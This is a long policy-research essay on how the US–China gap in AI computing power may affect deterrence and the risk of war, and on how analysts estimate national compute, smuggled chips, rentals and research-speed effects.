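# How unequal computing power affects peace between AI-capable states, and the research needed to measure it

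## How compute could affect peace between states

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. It depends on chips and on the data centres and power that run them. A few countries and companies hold most of it, and the United States is well ahead of China, which is well ahead of every other country. Researchers in international relations and AI policy have begun to ask how this inequality affects the chance of war between AI-capable states, meaning states whose government or firms can develop advanced models or run them at large scale.

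In *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) ask how gaps in computing capacity between nations affect gaps in national power. The effect on peace also depends on what rivals do once they notice those gaps. Much of the writing looks ahead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most or all cognitive tasks as well as people. But the question can arise before AGI, because a rival that is merely faster at cyber operations or weapons research may be worrying enough.

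### What compute is for, and why governments can count it

AI has three technical inputs, according to Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*: data, algorithms and compute, plus skilled people to put them together. In training, a program works through a vast body of data and adjusts the numbers inside the model; engineers measure the work in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Labs also spend compute on experiments, trying many ideas before they commit to a big training run. And once a model exists, every copy that answers a question or carries out a task needs chips to run on. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and training on one side and serving users on the other, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). (Epoch AI is a research group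 that tracks trends in AI.)

The compute a state uses for training affects how good its best model is, and the compute it uses for experiments affects how soon it gets a better one. The compute left for running models determines how much work they can do at once. If a model can do the job of an analyst or a programmer, running more copies starts to resemble having a larger workforce.

Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy, and many people can use them at once without depleting them. Chips are physical objects, so a seller can refuse to ship them and a buyer can count them. A large cluster needs thousands of chips in one place and draws enough electricity to be detectable. Sastry and colleagues conclude that compute is the input governments can most easily see and restrict. Compute is attractive as a measure partly because AI capability is hard to measure directly. Rendall,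 Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Tests of what models can do are also imprecise.

### The supply chain

Several stages of chip production each depend on one or two firms. Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 80 to 95 percent, while Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* puts its share of total compute at a little over 60 percent. Google probably accounts for part of the difference, because it designs its own chips and rents out time on them instead of selling them.

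Nvidia and Google design their own AI chips, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost all the leading ones. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon and are built only by the Dutch company ASML. Each processor must also be joined to high-bandwidth memory through advanced packaging. Memory and packaging were the tightest supply constraints in 2025. Epoch AI found that the four largest chip designers took over 90 percent of the world's supply of both, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic production. All three major memory suppliers had effectively sold out, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*.

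The finished chips go into data centres. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. Electricity supply also limits computing capacity. OpenAI's computing fleet grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough power for roughly 1.5 million American homes.

A government that controls one stage of chip production can restrict a rival's access to compute, as the United States has done with export controls on chips and the tools for making them. Much of the world's chip supply is also concentrated in Taiwan, which China claims. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to escalate into war.

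### Deterrence, bargaining and stability

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to do something by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. Between nuclear powers, the expected loss is retaliation. If each side's weapons can survive the other's first strike, neither can attack on a large scale without suffering devastation in return. This is the doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Bargaining means settling a dispute through offers and demands while both sides know that force is the alternative. Deterrence and bargaining are hard to separate in practice because a threat that a rival believes changes the deal it will accept.

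Strategic stability is a condition in which rival states have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race in building arms. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), a study of superpower arms control, follows the usual practice of calling the first part crisis stability and the second arms race stability. Officials often use the phrase far more loosely. In *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, Acton (2013) cites Edward Warner, an American arms negotiator, who found it used for anything from the absence of a reason to shoot first to peaceful and harmonious relations in general. The narrow sense is more useful here because it is possible to check whether it holds.

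Acton's Cold War cases include strains on both crisis stability and arms race stability. In August 1978, two Soviet submarines came dangerously close to the American East Coast, where their missiles could easily reach bombers on the ground. The United States raised the alert at five bases and dispersed the planes. That made the bombers safer, but moving nuclear forces in a hurry can also look like preparation for an attack. In the arms race case, Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev had accepted an inferior nuclear force until early 1962, when he learned that the Americans had examined a first-strike plan during the Berlin crisis of the previous summer. Fear for the survival of Soviet weapons seems to have contributed to his decisions to send missiles to Cuba and order a major build-up of long-range forces.

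In 1972 the superpowers signed a treaty limiting missile defences. Its preamble, which *Russia in Global Affairs* quotes, links those limits to a slower race in offensive arms. A side that doubts its missiles will get through has a reason to build more of them.

*Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Thomas Schelling, the economist most closely associated with strategic stability, raises a serious objection to the concept. It argues that political disputes cause wars, and that the record offers little support for the idea that weapons bring on wars nobody wanted. Acton agrees that politics comes first, but replies that when relations are already bad, military forces that reward whoever fires first make them more dangerous. Unequal compute should likewise be treated as something that could add to the danger between hostile states, since nobody expects friendly states to fight over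 a gap in chips.

### From chips to decisions

A gap in chips reaches questions of war and peace only through a chain of causes:

compute → AI capability → national power → leaders' beliefs → behaviour

Any of these links can be weak, including the one between compute and capability. For over a decade, models trained with more compute have generally been better. Yet the lead of the best American models over the best Chinese ones shrank from an estimated 12 to 14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening its chip controls, according to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. IAPS responds to this kind of evidence by arguing that when methods become more efficient, the side with more chips uses the same methods to train larger models and serve more people. Both observations can hold, since a follower might be only months behind in the quality of its best model but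 still able to run far fewer copies of it.

The large claims concern how AI capability becomes power. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up research on undersea sensing tenfold. Within ten years, the field would make the progress that planners had expected to take a century, and submarines built to hide nuclear missiles for decades might no longer be able to hide. But armed forces can benefit from AI only if they can adopt it. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, expected adoption to matter more than the technology.

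Leaders act on their beliefs about power, which may be wrong. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller argues that a state could attack because it fears a rival will soon be able to use AGI to carry out a disarming strike, even if such a strike is technically infeasible. Leaders may also underestimate a threat. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will scale to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). A government that shares this scepticism may be unconcerned by a compute gap that would alarm a government that expects scaling to succeed.

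A frightened government can still choose whether to build, sabotage, negotiate, steal or wait. James Fearon, in the same collection as Mueller, argues that nuclear weapons will go on protecting the states that have them, so even a country with enormous AI-driven advantages could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. If he is right, the weaker side might be alarmed but do nothing drastic. Governments' actions, such as export controls and crash building programmes, in turn change who has the compute.

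### Would a large gap calm rivals or alarm them?

One hypothesis is that a large gap in compute makes conflict less likely. The weaker state sees that it cannot catch up, so it does not spend money trying, and it sees that it would lose a fight, so it settles. The AI company Anthropic makes a version of this argument in a 2026 policy paper. It claims that tighter controls on compute and on the copying of models could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months for the United States and its allies, and that this lead would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on AI safety. Anthropic has a commercial stake in that lead, and its claim is about talks between experts rather than war. Sarah Kreps offers a more general reason for hope, arguing that the worst danger lies in a long period when nobody knows what rivals can do. Kreps is writing about the speed of AI development, but by the same logic an obvious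 gap would be safer than an uncertain one.

The opposite hypothesis is that a large gap alarms the weaker side, which fears what the leader will later do with its advantage. Some writers fear a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others and keep that position. Rivals who expected this might risk nuclear war to prevent it, according to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) focuses on the danger to the nuclear balance. Rendall and colleagues note that states that feared a rival's future advantage have started preventive wars before, but they give reasons to doubt that this would happen again. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might fail to stop the rival's programme, and both leading countries have nuclear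 weapons.

Pruet and colleagues show how the same gap in compute could lead to peace or war, depending on how AI capability grows with compute. Suppose one state leads and the other is permanently behind. If capability improves gradually as resources grow, the weaker state loses more by attacking than by living with the gap. If capability jumps at some threshold and the jump brings decisive advantage, the weaker state may lose more by waiting than by going to war. No one yet knows the actual relationship between compute and capability.

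Unequal compute can also affect the two parts of strategic stability differently. A follower with no hope of matching the leader might stop racing and, for the same reason, be more tempted to strike the leader's data centres. There may therefore be no single answer, even in principle, to whether compute concentration is "stabilising". A theorist can argue consistently for either effect, and choosing between the arguments takes evidence about particular steps in each.

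### States as actors, firms as owners

Governments sign treaties and command armies, but they own little of the world's compute. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Much of this is because companies can spend more than governments do. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, while the US defence department's whole budget for research, development and testing was about $140 billion in 2025. Companies can spend this much because they expect customers to pay for what the chips produce.

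National totals of compute are misleading for some purposes. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so a list of owners would barely show them. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* adds that the best model depends on how much compute a single project can gather. Google, which probably has the most compute of any American company, has only about 15 percent of the world's advanced supply. A country with five times as many chips as its rival could still lose the lead if it split them among competing firms while the rival pooled its own.

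Treating "American compute" as one quantity does little harm when assessing long-run economic strength, but it could do a lot in a crisis, when what matters is how much computing the government can commandeer and how fast. Pruet and colleagues propose to track this speed as Compute Mobilization Latency, the time between a decision to turn computing to a national purpose and the moment the capacity comes online. A rival may not distinguish between government and private compute. If Beijing regards an American lab as an arm of the American state, the lab's chips will add to its fears regardless of who owns them.

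### What would count as a measurement

*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, criticizes the field because most claims about AI and war have rested on literature reviews, scenarios and illustrative games. To measure the effect of unequal compute, researchers would divide one state's compute by a rival's and state whether they counted chips owned, chips rented or output delivered. They would choose an observable outcome, such as an order to raise an alert or a player's choice in a wargame, and compare cases that differ in the compute ratio but are otherwise similar. They would then report the size of the effect with a margin of error. For example, a hypothetical study might find that raising the ratio from two to ten increased the share of players who chose to attack by six percentage points, with a margin of error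 of eight points. That result would not establish whether a higher ratio makes attacks more or less likely, but it would rule out a very large effect, which essays on the subject cannot do.

In 2023, CSIS researchers had 29 people, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, play through a fictional crisis between two nuclear powers. They randomly assigned the players to two groups and gave only one group an estimate of the rival's AI capabilities. The briefings were otherwise identical. The two groups' initial crisis strategies showed no statistically significant difference.

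The game did measure players' choices, but it provides little evidence about compute gaps. If the groups were about equal in size, it could reliably detect only a huge difference, such as roughly a quarter of one group choosing an option that three-quarters of the other chose. It also varied what players knew about the rival's AI, but not how far ahead the rival was. A larger game could use the same design and vary the gap.

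Better measurements of computing power could lead analysts to neglect factors that are harder to measure. Acton recalls that Cold War analysts built elaborate models of first strikes around the hardness of missile silos and the accuracy of warheads because those were easy to quantify. The models left out emotion, bad advice and misperception, which were harder to quantify. Similarly, researchers can already estimate how many chips a company has to within a factor of two or so, but how a head of government interprets that number is still mostly guesswork.

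## Measuring how much compute each state can use

Most estimates of a country's compute begin with the accounts of chip companies. Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter but does not consistently say how many chips of each model it sold. Epoch AI estimates these numbers by splitting the revenue among models, drawing on the company's remarks to investors, and then dividing each model's revenue by its price per chip. For example, if one model brought in $20 billion at $40,000 per chip, Nvidia sold 500,000 of them. An analyst who sets the price 10 percent too low will count about 11 percent too many chips.

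Analysts then convert fast and slow chips to a common unit, often the H100 equivalent, which is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip launched in late 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* measures that capacity in operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a compact but fairly coarse format. Some newer estimates use B300 equivalents instead. By Nvidia's specifications, a B300 does more than twice as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so confusing the units can throw off an estimate of a country's compute by more than a factor of two. Both units are based on a chip's rated speed, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) cautions that its speed in real work may differ.

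Assigning the chips to owners takes more guesswork. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI splits that half among Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle using outside analysts' estimates, then checks the result against what each company says it spent on equipment. An error in the split doesn't change the American total, because all five companies are American. Errors about China are more serious, because buyers there have reasons to hide what they have.

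### Buildings, customs records and workloads

Researchers can estimate a data centre's compute from satellite images of its cooling equipment. Computers turn almost all their electricity into heat, so the amount of cooling indicates how much power the chips can draw. Dividing that by the power each chip needs gives the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies this method to a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, along with company disclosures and evidence about which chips Huawei had available. It estimates that the site has 170 megawatts of power and computing equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is about half as much computing per watt as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Part of the gap may come from differences in how the two companies count power, but Huawei's chips also do less work per watt than Nvidia's.

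Electrical power alone is therefore a poor basis for comparing countries. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) estimate that data-centre capacity at the end of 2026 will be 56 gigawatts in the United States and more than 24 in China, a ratio of about 2.3 to 1. Their totals include ordinary servers as well as AI chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts only the power used for AI chips and gives China about 11 percent of the world total. SemiAnalysis, Everlyn and Patel's firm, which sells data on the industry, found that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. China's largest data-centre tenant files no annual report with American regulators, and several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange.

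Surveys of known sites, by contrast, undercount compute because they miss sites that nobody has found. The Federal Reserve (2026) charted AI clusters from Epoch's data and treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds. It left China out of its chart of planned clusters because it lacked information.

Customs records cover more of the world. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate, based on these records and domestic production figures, that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, a ratio of roughly 7 to 1.

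China also has an official total, which *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives as 788 exaflops in June 2025, or 788 quintillion 16-bit operations per second. An H100 performs about one quadrillion, so this equals about 800,000 H100s. The research firm IDC expected 1,037 exaflops by the end of that year, or a little over a million H100s. Epoch's work on smuggling implies about two million for the same date. Chinese officials may leave out smuggled chips or privately run clusters, but we can't check this from the published total.

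ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated China's computing power from both supply and demand. One of its writers added up every chip that Chinese companies could have bought, made, smuggled or rented, and got about 2.7 million H100 equivalents. Another estimated how much compute Chinese developers would need to train and serve their models, and got about 2.8 million. Training makes up the largest share of the second estimate. Casual users account for very little of it, although an official survey counted 602 million users of generative AI in China. The close agreement is encouraging, but the two writers may share assumptions because they work for the same newsletter. The second writer also warns that a demand estimate can always miss a whole category of use.

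### Smuggled and idle chips

Epoch estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in the country. The evidence comes largely from indictments and journalism, which cover smugglers who were caught or who talked. As recently as May 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* put even the highest smuggling estimates typically in the tens of thousands of chips.

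RAND was more worried about another leak, in which Huawei used a proxy company to obtain about 3 million dies from TSMC. Dies are the pieces of silicon that go into processors, and RAND estimated that these were equivalent to roughly 1 million H100s. If Huawei turned all of them into working processors, they would make up about half of China's stock at the end of 2025. An analyst who looked only at Chinese factories and legal imports would have missed them.

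Trade statistics give a partial check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) found a far larger mismatch with Taiwan, with China reporting 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports shipping to China. Much of this mismatch has an innocent cause. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sent them, so a server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China counts as an import from Taiwan in China's figures but not as an export to China in Taiwan's. The category also covers ordinary servers, but the servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and only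 AI servers cost that much.

Nanos and his colleagues, also at SemiAnalysis, conclude that over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At the ratio of chips to power in OpenAI's fleet, that would be about 1.4 million H100 equivalents, near the top of Epoch's range. But their figure comes almost a year later than Epoch's, and smuggling during 2026 could account for much of the difference.

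Some chips that have arrived are not being used. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 has the processing speed of an H100 and more memory. Adding that stockpile to the two million or so in Epoch's estimate would raise China's estimated compute by 30 percent, even though the stored chips are not running. An analyst who counts chips by location and follows American export rules, which treat Hong Kong as part of China, would include the stockpile, while one who counts working capacity would exclude it at least until Beijing approves the imports.

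### Where chips sit, who owns them and who uses them

Governments have some power over chips on their territory and some over companies based there, but the chips on a country's territory can be very different from those its companies hold. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) maps the positions that countries hold in the AI supply chain. Swiss-based companies hold nine positions, but production and operations on Swiss soil account for only one. Vietnamese companies hold one, while Vietnam's territory hosts four. Liu and Turobov add that neither location nor company nationality alone gives a government control.

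Renting makes it harder to measure how much compute each state can use. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, gained access to more than 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Norway (Morales 2026, *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*). The data centre belonged to a British company, Nscale, which signed the contract with a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore. Those chips count as Norwegian by location, British by operator and Chinese by user. The subsidiary provided 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025, yet Nscale's filings for an American stock listing never mentioned ByteDance directly. The deal was small, and it became public because Nscale wanted to sell shares. A provider with no such plans could have kept it private.

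Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much compute Chinese customers rent, because the companies do not publish lists of their customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that of about 20 million H100 equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025, about 9 million are available to rent. Chinese companies surely rent only a fraction of these, but even a small fraction would matter because China's own stock is small. Suppose American companies use 14 million H100 equivalents and Chinese companies use 2 million at home, a ratio of 7 to 1. If the Chinese companies also rent 1 million in Malaysia, the ratio drops to 4.7 to 1.

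The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted such rentals in November 2026. BIS (2026) describes its rule as closing a route through data centres in third countries. The rule requires a licence where a data centre provides "significant" compute to companies based in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Licence applications could give American officials a record of rentals that no public dataset contains. The requirement could also lead customers to use better-hidden subsidiaries.

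### One comparison under several rules

In December 2026, Pilz and Khan published estimates of American and Chinese compute in B300 equivalents, projected to the end of the year. They put the American-to-Chinese ratio at about 11 to 1 when counting chips by location and 8.1 to 1 when counting by the user's home country. If the American figure is about the same under both methods, Chinese users have roughly a third more compute than is located in China, because they also use chips abroad.

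Pilz and Khan estimate that the five largest American developers have, on average, 10 times as much compute as the five largest Chinese ones, with an 80 percent interval of 6 to 18. OpenAI has about 1.8 million B300 equivalents and ByteDance's AI division, Seed, has about 350,000, a ratio of only about 5 to 1. The other four American developers must therefore lead the other four Chinese ones by more than 10 to 1, which means China's compute is more unevenly spread than America's.

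On a common scale, OpenAI's compute more than doubled in the year between Epoch AI's estimate of 1.7 million H100 equivalents and the 1.8 million figure, which uses a different unit. That growth is plausible for a company that planned to triple its compute spending in 2026.

The ratio falls from 10:1 to 6.2:1 when Pilz and Khan compare the same top-five developers by memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data between its memory and its processor. To generate text, a chip has to reread the model's parameters from memory for each small piece of text, so its processor is often idle until the data arrives. Training does more arithmetic on each piece of data fetched, so processing speed matters more. Nvidia designed the H20 chip to be legal to sell in China. By Nvidia's specifications, it has about 15 percent of the H100's 8-bit processing speed but around 20 percent more memory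 bandwidth, so 100,000 H20s are equivalent to about 15,000 H100s by processing speed and about 120,000 by memory bandwidth.

Switching the unit from speed to bandwidth lowers the estimate almost to the bottom of Pilz and Khan's interval. An analyst who reports the interval but not the choice of unit therefore discloses only part of the uncertainty.

Estimates of newly added compute differ even more. IFP, a Washington think tank, calculated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much new AI compute as China in 2026 if the US government banned all chip exports and nobody smuggled any. If it instead approved sales of the B30A, a chip Nvidia proposed for the Chinese market, the ratio would fall below 4 to 1. A country's total compute changes more slowly because it includes chips from previous years. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage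 in total compute at about 9 to 1.

| What the ratio compares | Estimate by | US to China |
|---|---|---|
| Power of all data centres, end of 2026 | Everlyn and colleagues | 2.3 to 1 |
| AI compute added since 2022, by final location | Epoch AI | about 7 to 1 |
| AI compute by location, end of 2026 | Pilz and Khan | 11 to 1 |
| AI compute by user's home country, end of 2026 | Pilz and Khan | 8.1 to 1 |
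| Average of top five developers, by speed | Pilz and Khan | 10 to 1 |
| Average of top five developers, by memory bandwidth | Pilz and Khan | 6.2 to 1 |
| OpenAI against ByteDance's Seed | Pilz and Khan | about 5 to 1 |
| New compute in 2026, no exports or smuggling | IFP | 31 to 1 |

Two of these rows should agree more closely. Epoch counts AI compute by location, as do Pilz and Khan, yet one estimate is about 7 to 1 and the other is 11 to 1. They cover different periods, and the American build-out during 2026 may explain some of the gap. Different allowances for smuggling could explain the rest. Until somebody runs both models on the same dates with the same assumptions, it is hard to know whether the lead grew or the methods differ.

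### The largest pool against the national total

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that compute should be the main unit of measurement in technological competition between the United States and China. It also warns of "legibility theater", in which analysts measure what is easy to quantify instead of what matters. A country's total compute may be an example of this if, as AI Futures Project argues, the best model depends on how much compute a single project can gather. Such a project needs chips that run compatible software and are connected by fast networks, and the country's other chips may add little.

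The five leading American developers together used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, on Epoch AI's median estimates, or under a third of the roughly 20 million sold. OpenAI, the largest user, had 1.7 million, close to the total Epoch's figures imply for all of China. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that also puts OpenAI level with the entire Chinese AI industry. On that evidence, if Beijing had ordered every Chinese company to hand its chips to one project, that project would have had about as much compute as OpenAI. The American lead in national compute would still have been 7 to 1 or more. The first objection Parrack considers to relying on that lead is that China might pool its compute when the United States cannot.

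Such a pool would be less useful than its size suggests. The Chinese companies would have to stop serving customers, and the project would have to train across Huawei and Nvidia chips, which need different software, in data centres hundreds of kilometres apart. But for any job that involves running many separate copies of a model, scattered chips will do nearly as well as one big cluster. The United States might also respond by pooling its own developers' chips, and the five American developers together had three times China's total.

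The size of a single site is easier to observe but may not be the right measure. Epoch estimates that the Horinger data centre has 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, a ratio of about 14 to 1. China may have larger sites, which would make the true ratio lower. Developers can also train models across several sites if the connections between them are good enough.

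Researchers could test the importance of pools by recording each developer's compute and its country's total every quarter, then checking which better predicts the quality of the developer's models a year later. Pools and totals have grown together, so their effects are hard to separate. Leases could help, because a lease between two developers in the same country changes their pools without changing the national total. For example, SpaceXAI owns the Colossus 1 data centre, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic, another American developer, as its user. If pools matter, the company that gains the chips should improve faster relative to the one that gives them up. A single lease would prove little, especially as Anthropic was securing compute elsewhere at the same time, but a few dozen could be informative.

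That test covers companies. For states, the most important thing to measure is the mobilization delay that Pruet and colleagues propose to track, and measuring it would require a drill. A government could ask several cloud companies to free a fixed number of chips for a harmless joint training run, then record how many were working together after a week, a month and three months. If 80 percent were working together within a month, the national total would be a fair measure of what the state could use in a long crisis. If only 10 percent were, the largest existing pool of chips would be a better guide.

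### How much of the world Epoch AI can see

Epoch AI has the most complete public data on AI compute, but its datasets cover very different shares of the world. *AI Chip Owners* has the widest scope, covering chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei that make up most of the world's AI compute since 2022. Epoch acknowledges that the dataset misses some owners and has weaker coverage before 2023. It identifies the five American companies that hold 71 percent of the total, but assigns much of the remainder to broad groups such as Chinese customers. Epoch has not counted the chips directly, and it inferred even the named holdings mostly from revenue and spending.

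The dataset on users covers five American developers, which use about 30 percent of world compute, and no Chinese developers. Its 90 percent interval for Google DeepMind runs from 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents because Google does not disclose how it divides its chips among DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products. The import data are meant to cover every country, and they place about 18 percent of compute outside the United States and China. Epoch's smuggling estimate covers between 1 and 8 percent of world compute and excludes Chinese rentals abroad, which may be just as large. The directory of data centres covers an unknown share of sites, because nobody knows how many have not been found.

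None of these datasets gives a figure for military use. The closest public evidence may be Chinese government records. Kondi (2026) combined these records with trade and corporate data to trace restricted Nvidia chips to users in China, including universities, in *Covert Compute*, a report from the investigative non-profit C4ADS. Some Chinese universities do defence research, so their purchases are worth investigating, although the purchases do not show what the chips were for.

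### A dataset by state and year

Scholars of war have long had annual figures for each state's military spending. Researchers who want to know whether compute gaps affect crises need similar annual data on compute, but with several measures for each state. A planner who worries about attacks on data centres needs to know how many chips are at each location, while someone comparing the pace of research needs to know how much compute each state's largest developer has.

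| Entry for each state and year | Best evidence now | What outsiders cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Chips on its territory | Customs records, satellite images | Smuggled chips, chips in storage |
| Chips its companies own | Chip sales, company accounts | Purchases by unlisted companies |
| Chips its companies use | Power disclosures, known leases | Most cloud customers |
| Largest pool under one developer | Estimates for a few large labs | Division of chips inside big companies |
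| Chips the state could take over in 90 days | Emergency laws, government contracts | How many would work together |
| Military and intelligence use | Procurement records | Nearly all classified use |

The compilers should store the number of chips of each model and let users convert the counts. A researcher could switch from H100 to B300 equivalents, or from speed to memory bandwidth, without starting again. Every chip should appear once in each column that applies. The 2,000 chips in Norway would count toward Norway in the first row of the table, Britain in the second if Nscale owns them, and China in the third.

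Each entry also needs a range, but researchers can't get a range for the ratio between two countries by dividing one country's range by the other's. If Nvidia sold fewer chips than analysts think, American and Chinese compute are both lower and the ratio may hardly change. If smugglers moved more chips into China than analysts think, China's total is higher and the ratio of American to Chinese compute is lower. The compilers should publish a few thousand simulated versions of the whole table, each based on one consistent set of assumptions, so that researchers can calculate the ratio in each.

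The dataset should keep old estimates even after better ones become available, because they help show what leaders believed when they made decisions. In 2025, RAND still put the number of smuggled chips in the tens of thousands. A historian who explains leaders' decisions that year using Epoch's later median estimate of 660,000 may be assuming they knew something they didn't. Intelligence agencies may have known more than RAND, and their estimates could stay secret for decades.

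A first version could start in 2022, when Epoch's ownership data begin, and cover perhaps 20 states. Location and ownership would be the easiest columns to fill. Cloud companies could fill much of the third column by reporting the home countries of their large customers, even if they didn't name them. Military use would stay mostly blank, and the compilers should mark those entries as unknown, because readers would take a zero to mean that a state has no military compute. Outsiders could narrow some of the other gaps only with access to the sites, which requires an agreement on inspections.

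## Turning a compute lead into a research, economic or military lead

A state with ten times its rival's compute can use the extra chips to develop better models, to run its existing models as a workforce, or for weapons and military operations. The extra compute may help a lot in one of these uses and very little in another, so it does not necessarily give the state ten times the power. Researchers therefore need a separate estimate for each use. They have made some progress on estimating the effect on research speed but have barely started on weapons.

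### Faster research

Economists would describe the first relationship with an elasticity. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define this as the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. The research elasticity is the percentage rise in the speed of AI progress from a one percent rise in research compute. If it is the same at every scale, then:

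speed ratio = (compute ratio)^elasticity

At an elasticity of one, ten times the compute makes research ten times as fast. At zero, the extra chips add nothing.

Parrack, who works at the research group Forethought, estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. He thinks this might make its research about 1.9 times as fast if both labs had equally capable models. These estimates imply an elasticity of about 0.51. If we round this to 0.5, the speed ratio is the square root of the compute ratio. The tenfold average lead of the top five American developers would then make their research about 3.2 times as fast, and the interval around that lead, 6 to 18 times, would make it 2.4 to 4.2 times as fast.

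| Compute ratio | Speed ratio at elasticity 0.3 | At 0.5 | At 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| 18 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 7.6 |

For a tenfold lead, moving from 0.3 to 0.7 changes estimated research speed more than moving across the whole interval for the compute ratio does at 0.5. More accurate chip counts would therefore leave most of the uncertainty about research speed unresolved.

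Several papers use 0.5, which is a reasonable and widely shared guess, but none of them measured it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) calibrates its model to an example by the AI Futures Project. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) and a takeoff model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assume the same value. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that experiments and researchers' labour matter about equally, which also amounts to 0.5.

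There are two good reasons to expect a value below one. First, teams working in parallel duplicate each other's work, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls "stepping on toes". Second, chips can test an idea only after someone has thought of it. This second limit matters less if a lab can substitute compute for people.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how far the labs shifted from people to compute as chips became cheaper relative to wages. It measures this with an elasticity of substitution, where a value above one means that either input can largely replace the other, and zero means that adding more of one is no use without more of the other. The first model gave 2.58. The second, which allowed for experiments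 near the frontier getting more expensive as models grow, gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions about whether compute can replace people, depending on the model used.

The data are also weak. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the headcounts do not separate researchers from other staff. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that most compute spending at AI labs goes to experiments, which is hard to reconcile with that assumption.

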